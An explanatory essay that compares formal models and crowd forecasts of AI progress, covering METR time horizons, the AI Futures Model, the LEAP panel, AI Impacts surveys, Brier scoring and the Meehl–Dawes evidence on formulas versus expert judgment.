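# Formal models or crowd forecasts: which to trust when they disagree about AI

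## What the two kinds of forecast are and how they are scored

People forecast the progress and effects of artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. Some build a formal model, which computes an answer from stated rules and inputs, so that anyone who starts from the same inputs gets the same result. Others gather a crowd forecast by asking many people for their judgment and merging the replies. The two kinds of forecast often disagree, sometimes by decades, and anyone who has to plan around AI must decide how to handle the disagreement.

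In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked AI experts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The experts sit on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in June 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median answer of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. In November, the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI development, gave a much earlier date for a related event. It expected AI to replace human AI researchers during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

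These are different milestones. Lifland and colleagues mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. LEAP's AGI must be on commercial sale and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. Even then, the question resolves only when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that such a system exists. A company could pass the first milestone well before the panel voted for the second. The 2050 date also assumes that the panel will vote this way before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the panel's figures imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

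Mismatches like these can produce very large gaps on their own. In a 2023 survey of thousands of published AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Many readers would treat these as the same idea, yet the same population of researchers dated them 69 years apart. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add that the framing of a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays fixed. They also find that people who share both definitions and information still disagree substantially. So the definitions, conditions and dates of two forecasts have to match before the gap between them counts as a real disagreement. In the 2026 case, some of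 the gap is real. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about 20% for their AGI by 2039.

### Formal models

The simplest formal model is a trend extrapolation, which fits a curve to past values and extends it. Many AI forecasts of this kind start from the time horizon, a measure kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI. It then fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to how long the tasks take skilled people. The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. The 80% time horizon is shorter, since an AI is more reliable on shorter tasks. In December 2025, METR measured a 50% time horizon of close to five hours for Anthropic's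 Claude Opus 4.5. This means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, not that it works for five hours.

The doubling time is the period in which the horizon grows by a factor of two. If the horizon is H₀ today and the doubling time is D months, then after t months the horizon is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D).

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time, D, at about 3.6 months. When LEAP's spring survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching 8 hours takes about 2.4 doublings, which would happen around the start of 2027 at METR's pace, or in autumn 2027 if D is twice as long. LEAP's median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach 8 hours by 2030, and its median superforecaster by 2028. These forecasts concern the same quantity on the same scale, so the disagreement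 is real, although METR published its estimate only after the panel had answered.

A structural model is more ambitious because it represents causes, such as computing power, research labour and automation, and simulates how they affect one another. The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model is an example. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the process into three stages: AI automates coding, then "research taste" (skill in choosing which research to pursue), and then an intelligence explosion follows, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would fire all its human software engineers rather than give up. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original version of the model used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute (computing power adjusted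 for gains in algorithmic efficiency) this milestone requires.

A fitted line assumes that progress continues as before, whereas a structural model simulates feedback, in which each gain in automation can speed up the next. Lifland and colleagues ran both kinds side by side in November 2026. Extending the trend in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027 as the date when AI would replace human researchers. For the full model, they kept only the simulated histories in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was their reading of a recent METR estimate. The median date was then February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later because the implied growth was slower. A structural model can therefore shift a forecast in either direction, depending on the inputs the modellers choose.

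### Crowd forecasts

A crowd forecast can come from a one-off survey, a standing panel, a forecasting platform, a tournament or a market. Each round of Grace's survey is a one-off snapshot of what researchers think. A standing panel such as LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show who changed their mind.

On a forecasting platform, users post forecasts and revise them whenever they like, and the site combines them into a running estimate. Metaculus, the best-known platform for AI questions, has more than 1,000 responses to its AGI question, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts. In December 2024, these averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. A tournament has a fixed set of questions and recruited participants. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, 33 superforecasters considered AGI under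 the Metaculus definition, which includes robotic abilities. Their median forecast gave a 25% chance by 2048, two decades later than the Metaculus date for the same probability. But the XPT forecasts predate ChatGPT, and 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in AI.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, traders as a group put the chance at about 30%. At the start of 2026, prediction markets on AGI had central estimates in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues. Who takes part may matter more than whether they trade or answer a poll. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared a market with polls in which teams stated probabilities, using data from a large, multi-year forecasting competition. The two systems were statistically tied, and small elite crowds beat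 larger ones under both.

Organisers select such an elite from either superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy, or domain experts, who are chosen for their knowledge of the subject whether or not anyone has ever scored their forecasts. The term "superforecaster" began with a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, where researchers gave the label to the most accurate 2% of participants in a given year. The company Good Judgment has since added top performers from its own public contests. The questions were mostly geopolitical, so superforecasters have shown skill at predicting, mostly over short periods, but no special knowledge of AI.

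### How LEAP works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the US public. The first three surveys included 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The organisers send out five or six questions roughly once a month and plan to continue for at least three years. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

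The questions cover inputs to AI (such as investment and electricity), capabilities, adoption, effects on society, and broad scenarios. Some ask for the probability of an event, and others ask for a quantity. For a quantity, forecasters usually give a median, a 25th percentile (the value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below) and a 75th percentile. Every question has written rules for deciding the answer, and many also have a historical baseline.

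The results of such a panel could depend on who agrees to join. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of the experts invited. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of the invited group but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences. The main results barely changed, but reweighting can only correct for traits the organisers measured.

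LEAP's panelists also settle some of the questions by their own vote, which has already caused one misreading. Murphy and colleagues first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of the world. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the 23% is therefore a prediction of how panelists will vote. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate can still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute later changed its wording.

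### Scoring a probability

A question is resolved once its answer is known, and anyone can then score the forecasts. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over many questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

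One LEAP question was how likely AI is to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2030. The median expert said 20.4%. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP study, said 40%, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

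| Forecast | Score if the answer is yes | Score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 40% | (1 − 0.40)² = 0.36 | (0 − 0.40)² = 0.16 |
| Median expert, 20.4% | (1 − 0.204)² = 0.63 | (0 − 0.204)² = 0.04 |

Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily and rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², and its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected score is lowest only when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and LEAP bases its accuracy prizes on such rules.

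Forecasters can also score well by reading a question's terms closely. For the 2027 version of the same question, Mayland answered 2%, mainly because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. Even a correct proof by an AI in 2026 would come too late. The 2% therefore reflects the institute's waiting period as much as AI's ability at mathematics, and readers could learn little about Mayland's view of AI from a good score on it.

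### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for other percentages. A single event cannot test this, because forecasts of 40% and 20% are both compatible with either outcome. Accuracy also depends on separating likely events from unlikely ones. If five of ten questions resolve yes, someone who says 50% to all ten is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Someone else says 80% to five of them, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. This second forecaster is equally well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.16.

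Large crowds' forecasts are fairly well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events occurred, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Scoring a median

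A median forecast of a quantity is scored differently from a probability. It is the value that the outcome has an even chance of exceeding, and the natural score is its distance from the actual outcome, measured in either absolute or proportional terms. LEAP asked what share of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide in 2027. Mayland's median was 2.2% and the expert median was 7.3%. If the true figure turns out to be 4.5%, Mayland will be closer in percentage points (2.3 away, against 2.8), but the experts will be closer in proportion, since they will be too high by a factor of 1.6 and Mayland too low by a factor of 2. For quantities that grow exponentially, as many in AI do, proportional error is usually the fairer measure.

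Percentiles other than the median are used to test whether a forecaster was overconfident, which distance from the median can't show. The standard scoring rule for these percentiles penalizes misses unequally on the two sides. For a 25th percentile, the penalty per unit is three times as large when the outcome falls below the forecast as when it falls above. Forecasters do best under this rule by giving the value they really think has a 25% chance of being too high. A panel's median also hides how much its members disagree. On LEAP's quantity questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to the experts' uncertainty about their own answers and 51% to disagreement between them.

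### Where the two kinds overlap

The difference between models and crowds is one of degree. Mayland, a member of a crowd, made a ride-hailing forecast by extrapolating a trend, starting from a baseline of 0.27% at the end of 2024 and assuming one doubling a year. Three doublings give 2.2% for 2027 and six give 17.3% for 2030, which are exactly Mayland's two medians. Mayland used judgment to choose the growth rate and, after considering regulation and manufacturing, to leave the result unadjusted.

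Modellers rely on judgment too. A formal model always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but those inputs may be no firmer than an expert's opinion. Lifland and colleagues concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and that people disagree strongly about how the trend will bend. Each member of the team therefore sets the inputs separately and gets a different date from the same equations. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows Daniel Kokotajlo's personal median for the automated coder moving from late 2029 to mid 2028 within about three months. The factor of 1.7 in the November forecast rests partly on METR's guess that "perhaps ≈80%" of a recent acceleration at Anthropic was due to AI.

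Forecasts written by AI systems are harder to classify, but they belong nearer to crowd forecasts than to formal models. Although software produces them, it does not follow stated rules that a reader could check step by step. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that pools the estimates of several leading language models. In a Metaculus contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found statistically indistinguishable from zero.

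## The case for giving formal models more weight

People who favour formal models do not usually claim that the models are reliable. *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced the current version of the AI Futures Project's structural model, warns readers not to trust the model completely and describes many of its inputs as guesses. It argues that anyone who forecasts AI has to weigh many considerations somehow. A model makes that weighing explicit, so a reader who disagrees with the forecast can find the assumption responsible, change it and see how far the date moves.

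Openness also helps modellers find their own mistakes. The group's previous model, built for its scenario *AI 2027*, predicted a superhuman coder about five years earlier than the new one did, and the modellers could trace the difference to specific causes. About two years came from overestimating how much partly automated research speeds up progress, because of a bug in the code, an optimistic interpolation method and a failure to allow for diminishing returns. Another year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff, another from the computing power that experiments need, and the last from revised parameters. Nobody can audit a survey's median this way if respondents don't record how they reached their answers.

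A model also makes it harder to dismiss a conclusion just because it feels wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, reported in December 2025 that he felt automated coding was closer than the model's output implied, but that he mostly went with the model. Extrapolation has led others to early dates that sounded strange at the time. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared the growth of computing power with estimates of what the human brain does, and each predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks these forecasts have held up well compared with what most of their contemporaries would have said. But Hans Moravec, who pioneered the method, used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Three forecasters are limited evidence, and the group says only that its "best guess" is that trend extrapolation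 has beaten unaided intuition overall.

### Formulas against expert judgment

Psychologists have much more evidence on that comparison. In 1954, Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts, sometimes with colleagues, and reaches a judgment. In the statistical or mechanical method, a formula combines the facts. Meehl had only a few studies, and they favoured the formula. Pollock records in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* that, according to Meehl's preface to a 1996 edition, later studies "tended overwhelmingly to come out in the same way".

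By the 1990s, 136 studies had compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, concluded that formulas almost always did at least as well as experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis combining the results of many studies, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially less accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, around half, the two methods were similarly accurate. Formulas kept their advantage over more experienced experts, and experts did relatively worse when the data included interviews.

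An average advantage of 10% is useful, but it cannot settle a disagreement of several decades. The reasons for the advantage matter more here, because they suggest where else to expect it. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) examines these reasons through several cases, including admissions to a graduate programme at the University of Oregon. Faculty members rated 111 students some years after admission. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated at only 0.19 with these later ratings (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one), although Dawes could compare the two for just 23 of the students. A formula with statistically fitted weights, using a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college, reached 0.38. A cruder formula, which put the same three measures on a common scale and weighted them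 equally, reached 0.48.

Fitted weights can do worse than equal ones because, in a small sample, the fitting picks up chance patterns in the data. Dawes advised having at least 15 or 20 observations for each variable before relying on fitted weights. An equally weighted formula can work with only two variables. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells Dawes's best-known example, which predicted whether a couple was happy from their rate of lovemaking minus their rate of arguments. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love.

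Dawes's explanation was that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and rated the overall severity. A formula that combined the recorded features predicted how long the patients lived, but the doctors' overall ratings did not.

Experts make errors partly because they judge similar cases inconsistently. Researchers have tested this by fitting formulas to an expert's past judgments, without using any information about the true outcomes. In a study of 29 clinical psychologists who diagnosed patients from a personality test, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on for 26 of the 29. Each formula applied the psychologist's usual policy the same way to every patient. The AI Futures Project does something similar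 when each member sets the model's inputs and uses its equations to calculate a date, although the members chose the equations themselves and nobody fitted them to past judgments.

This research applies only partly to AI. The psychologists could check a formula against dozens or hundreds of people whose outcomes they knew, but there are no past arrivals of AGI to check one against. Dawes considered a related case, an admissions committee that wants to predict how successful a student will be in twenty years but has no data on it. He advised using a simple formula anyway, because the alternative is for people to combine the same facts in their heads. That is reasonable if forecasters know which variables matter and the direction of each one's effect. More computing power and better benchmark scores surely bring advanced AI closer, but predicting a date also requires knowing how much of each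 is enough. The evidence is more direct for short-range questions about measurable quantities, and simple algorithms beat individual forecasters on some of these in the XPT.

### Extending an exponential

Dawes's results favour short formulas, and the shortest one that people use for AI extends an exponential trend. The formula for METR's time horizon is one example, with growth expressed as a doubling time. With a yearly growth factor g instead, a quantity that starts at R₀ becomes, after t years,

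R(t) = R₀ × g^t.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log R(t) = log R₀ + t × log g, which is a straight line when plotted against time. The forecaster plots the logarithms of past values, fits a line and extends it. The time needed to reach a target R* is

t = log(R*/R₀) / log g.

The AI Futures Project applied this to revenue. In late 2025, the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing by a factor of about 4.1 annually. The target was $100 trillion, which is 5,000 times the starting value and comparable to the output of the world economy. Since log 5,000 / log 4.1 is about 6, revenue would reach the target in about six years at that growth rate, around the end of 2031.

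The result depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting point. If revenue had been $40 billion instead of $20 billion, the date would come only six months earlier. If revenue merely doubled each year, the companies would need more than 12 years. Whether the growth will last therefore matters most. The modellers point out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, and they give this extrapolation only some weight. In general, they suggest assuming that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has.

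Someone who extrapolates in a straight line would make a very different forecast from the same figures. Revenue had risen from about $5 billion to $20 billion in a year. Adding another $15 billion every year gives $110 billion after six years, while the exponential gives about $95 trillion. Even if revised every year, the straight-line forecast would stay too low while exponential growth lasts, because each gain is larger than the last. After one year of growth by a factor of 4.1, revenue would be $82 billion, against a straight-line forecast of $35 billion. The forecaster would then add the latest gain of $62 billion and predict $144 billion for the following year, but the same growth rate would take revenue to $336 billion.

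### Why progress on a benchmark looks slow and then sudden

Benchmark scores need a different scale because they cannot exceed 100%. Forecasters often convert a score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. They then extend a straight line on that scale and convert it back into a percentage. Equal steps in log-odds produce unequal steps in the score:

| Log-odds | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
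|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

One step adds 3 percentage points at the bottom of the table and 23 in the middle. A benchmark usually has a few easy questions, a few very hard ones and many in between, so the score of an AI that improves steadily rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

Suppose that scores start at 2% and rise by one step on the log-odds scale every six months. After a year the score is 12%, and a straight line through the two points predicts 27% eighteen months later. The actual score would be 73%. Observers might conclude that AI progress had suddenly sped up, although its pace on the log-odds scale never changed. At higher scores, a straight line predicts too much. A forecaster who saw the score go from 50% to 73% in six months would expect 96% after another six, but it would be 88%.

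The log-odds line is still an assumption. Progress may not be steady on that scale, and the difficulty of the questions may be unevenly spread. But a forecaster who has to draw some line will do better with one that cannot go above 100% and that accounts for the many questions of medium difficulty.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model also represents the causes of these curves. Its main inputs are projections of the computing power and human labour available to the leading AI company. In the model, growth in both slows over time, because chip production, investment, energy supply and recruitment may all run into limits.

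The model multiplies computing power by software efficiency to get effective compute, its main measure of how capable AI is. If a company triples its computing power and finds algorithms that get the same result with half as much computing power, its effective compute rises sixfold.

Effective compute then determines what share of coding tasks AI can do, along the same kind of S-shaped curve that benchmark scores follow. As AI takes over more of the coding, the company can set up experiments faster. The benefit is limited because experiments also need computing power and people must still do the tasks that AI cannot. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. The faster it learns, the faster its software improves. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of the coding, and the cycle repeats.

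Whether the cycle speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If S is software efficiency and R is research effort, the model's equation for progress is

dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β),

where β measures the growing difficulty. Dividing both sides by S shows that the proportional growth rate is R/S^β. If β is 0.5 and software efficiency quadruples, the same research effort produces growth only half as fast. Research effort therefore has to keep rising merely to hold the growth rate steady. Under the inputs that Eli Lifland, another of the modellers, chose in December 2025, the median simulation did not produce runaway growth from research taste alone. Each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, however, the doublings got shorter.

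The simulations differ because the modellers do not know the true values of the inputs. They give each input a range, then repeatedly draw a value from every range and run the model with those values. The spread of the resulting dates is the model's forecast.

### Setting the threshold for an automated coder

To forecast a date from effective compute, the modellers must decide how much of it an automated coder requires. Their original method used METR's time horizons. They chose the horizon an automated coder would need, extended the trend until it reached that horizon, and worked out how much effective compute AI would have by then.

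People can reasonably disagree about the time horizon an automated coder would need. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% time horizon of one month would be enough or whether one of 100 years would be needed. The second is 1,200 times the first, or about ten doublings, which would take roughly three and a half years at one doubling every four months. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the requirement from three years to one, impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. After METR revised its measurements and tested newer AI models, the AI Futures Project also shortened its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). These and smaller changes moved Lifland's median for the automated coder from early 2032 to mid 2030.

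The shape of the trend matters even more than the threshold. The modellers think that doublings may become easier as horizons lengthen, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the forecast's dependence on this effect, noting that changing the one parameter that controls it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

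In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the threshold. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. A simplified version needs only three numbers, and Kokotajlo's estimates were:

- Uplift was 2 in August 2026.
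- The amount above 1 doubles every 5 months.
- An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That requires log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which would take 21 months and end in May 2028. Raising the threshold from 20 to the full model's median of 32 would add less than four months, so uncertainty about the threshold matters much less here than it did with time horizons.

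The arithmetic of automation gives a reason to expect the uplift above 1 to grow exponentially. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, the work takes 1 − f of its former time, so the uplift is 1/(1 − f). Subtracting 1 leaves f/(1 − f), which is the odds form of f. When the log-odds of f rise at a steady pace, f follows an S-shaped curve, while the odds, and therefore the uplift above 1, grow exponentially.

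The estimate of current uplift is much weaker than the arithmetic. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees gave an average estimate of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 lies between these results. With an uplift of 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029, a year later. The doubling time also draws on surveys of Anthropic's employees and the impressions of two other researchers. These people are at least judging the speed of today's work rather than the date of AGI.

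Lifland and colleagues found that the three anchors gave similar dates for the automated coder and called this "somewhat encouraging". The agreement deserves only modest weight, since the same people chose the inputs for all three and ran them through the same equations. After the modellers adjusted the results using their own judgment, their medians for the automated coder still ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030 and Lifland's was October 2070.

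### A shorter model with a similar answer

METR's note also tests whether the early dates depend on the model's complexity. Its version uses 8 parameters instead of 33 and drops time horizons and research taste. It makes several cautious assumptions, such as that AI never automates every research task. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation of AI research and development in 2032.

Anyone can roughly reproduce this result by hand. At the start of 2026, computing power was growing by a factor of 2.6 a year and software efficiency by a factor of about 5, so effective compute was growing by a factor of 13. METR assumes that effective compute must grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 to move automation one step up the log-odds scale, for example from 50% to 73%. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 17, or 13 months of growth. In January 2026, AI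 could do between 25% and 50% of the work. Going from the midpoint of 37.5% to 99% takes about five steps, which at 13 months each gives a date of autumn 2031. Using the low and high ends of METR's range for the step size instead gives dates of about 2029 and 2034.

The hand calculation leaves out the feedback from automation and the later slowdown in computing power, which would move the date in opposite directions. It shows that someone who expects a much later date has to dispute the growth of effective compute, the amount needed for each step, or the claim that automating these tasks is what matters. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence that either is true, because METR based its version on the AI Futures Model and took its parameter ranges from "educated guesses" in other work and from asking around. Meehl's formulas had passed tests on past data, but METR doubts that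 anyone can test its model on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

### How wording changes a survey's answer

The other half of the case for models is that some well-known polls have serious faults. The most cited are the surveys of published AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran with collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the latest, which had 2,778 respondents. This is the survey with the 69-year gap between machines that outperform people at every task and the full automation of labour. Separate groups of respondents dated the two milestones. A machine that can do every task in an occupation can presumably do the occupation, yet each of the three surveys produced a gap of more than sixty years:

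| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap has therefore existed since the first survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the average forecast in that survey put full automation of labour 122 years away.

Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they do not know its cause, but they suggest several possible explanations. The question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations did not. Respondents also considered specific occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, before estimating when all occupations could be automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Some may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations.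 Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite an instruction to consider only feasibility. If these explanations are right, some respondents were answering different questions, and part of the gap is not a contradiction. But readers of the headline date would not know which question respondents had in mind.

Such explanations are less plausible for a second experiment in the survey. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. For machines that can do every task, the first group reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the second after 34. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers. The median respondent asked when the chance would reach 50% said 20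 years, but the median respondent asked for the chance within 20 years said 30%.

This could not happen with a formal model, which produces a single curve. If the curve gives a 50% chance within 20 years, a user will get the same pair of numbers whether they start from the probability or the number of years. Grace and colleagues reply that nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. They add that even the later figure, 34 years, was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022, so researchers' expectations had moved earlier under either format. The surveys may therefore be better for tracking changes in opinion under fixed wording than for supplying a date.

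Changing one parameter in a model can move a forecast date from 2028 to 2049, an effect comparable in size to that of rewording a survey question. But a modeller can name the parameter, collect evidence about it or look for a method that avoids it, as Lifland and colleagues did with uplift. Survey researchers have seen the gap between tasks and occupations three times and still cannot explain it.

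### Little effort and missing respondents

Wording easily sways people's answers when they have not thought much about the question. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander suspects that many of the surveyed researchers made up their forecasts on the spot, choosing a time span that sounded reasonable. Alexander compared forecasts from 2016 and 2022 for the same 32 milestones. Respondents with a fixed date in mind would have given the same year in both surveys, while those who always say "ten years from now" would have given dates six years later in the second. The median date was three years later. New information could also have delayed some of the dates, but the 2022 respondents gave future dates for milestones that AI had already reached.

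The 2023 survey shows other signs of haste. About 7% of respondents (196 people) gave an event a lower chance of having happened by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues deleted those answers. They had tried to limit the burden by giving each person a random selection of questions, including only four of the 39 specific tasks.

The researchers who ran the survey accept much of the criticism. They say that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that large framing effects count against the accuracy of even the averaged answers. In defence, they argue that averages of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that AI researchers know the technology and how it has progressed. They recommend using the survey alongside trends in hardware, economic analysis and the views of skilled forecasters. Averaging reduces errors that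 differ from person to person, but not an error that the wording induces in everyone, however many people respond.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a response rate of 15% from 18,459 working email addresses, although the organisers offered everyone $50. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. If people who expect rapid progress are keener to discuss it, the published forecast dates will be too early.

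Grace and colleagues answer that surveys with such long invitation lists typically get response rates of around 10%. They kept the invitations vague so that people would not choose to take part because of the topic, and their checks for response bias found nothing large enough to change the results much. AI Impacts also found that 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad effects, compared with 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations. This suggests that seniority made little difference, but the comparison concerns AI's effects, not its timing. It also doesn't show how respondents differ from equally senior people who ignored the invitation.

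### How averaging changes the published date

Researchers still have to combine survey answers into a single forecast. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve, to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski reanalysed the data to see how much these choices affect the forecast.

Replacing the gamma distribution with curves that match all three of each respondent's answers exactly barely changed the combined forecast, since most of the original fits were acceptable. Some fit poorly because a gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters and can't always match three answers. For one person who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

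The averaging rule had a large effect. Suppose five people put the chance of full automation by some year at 0%, 0%, 5%, 40% and 90%. The mean is 27% and the median is 5%. A few confident people pull the mean up here, and for distant years a few doubters pull it down. If a quarter of respondents give almost no chance for centuries to come, the mean cannot go much above 75% in that time, however certain everyone else is, while the median reaches 80% as soon as half of the respondents do.

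This helps to explain the published results. For all occupations, the mean probability of full automation reaches 20% in 2051 but does not reach 80% until 2843. For all tasks, it reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight and used medians, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A reader could therefore take the date by which experts see an even chance of full automation to be 2047 (tasks), 2116 (occupations) or 2073 (combined).

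In practice, most readers see the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and the seventh gave both that and the date for occupations. Grace and colleagues aren't to blame, since their abstract reports both.

The researchers also registered their analysis before they ran the survey, so they did not choose the averaging rule to suit the answers. AI Impacts has since published Adamczewski's critique on its website and plans to use the accompanying code for future surveys. Readers can use the code to switch between averaging rules and compare the results, which gives the survey some of the openness of a formal model. But the comparison does not establish which rule to use, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean.

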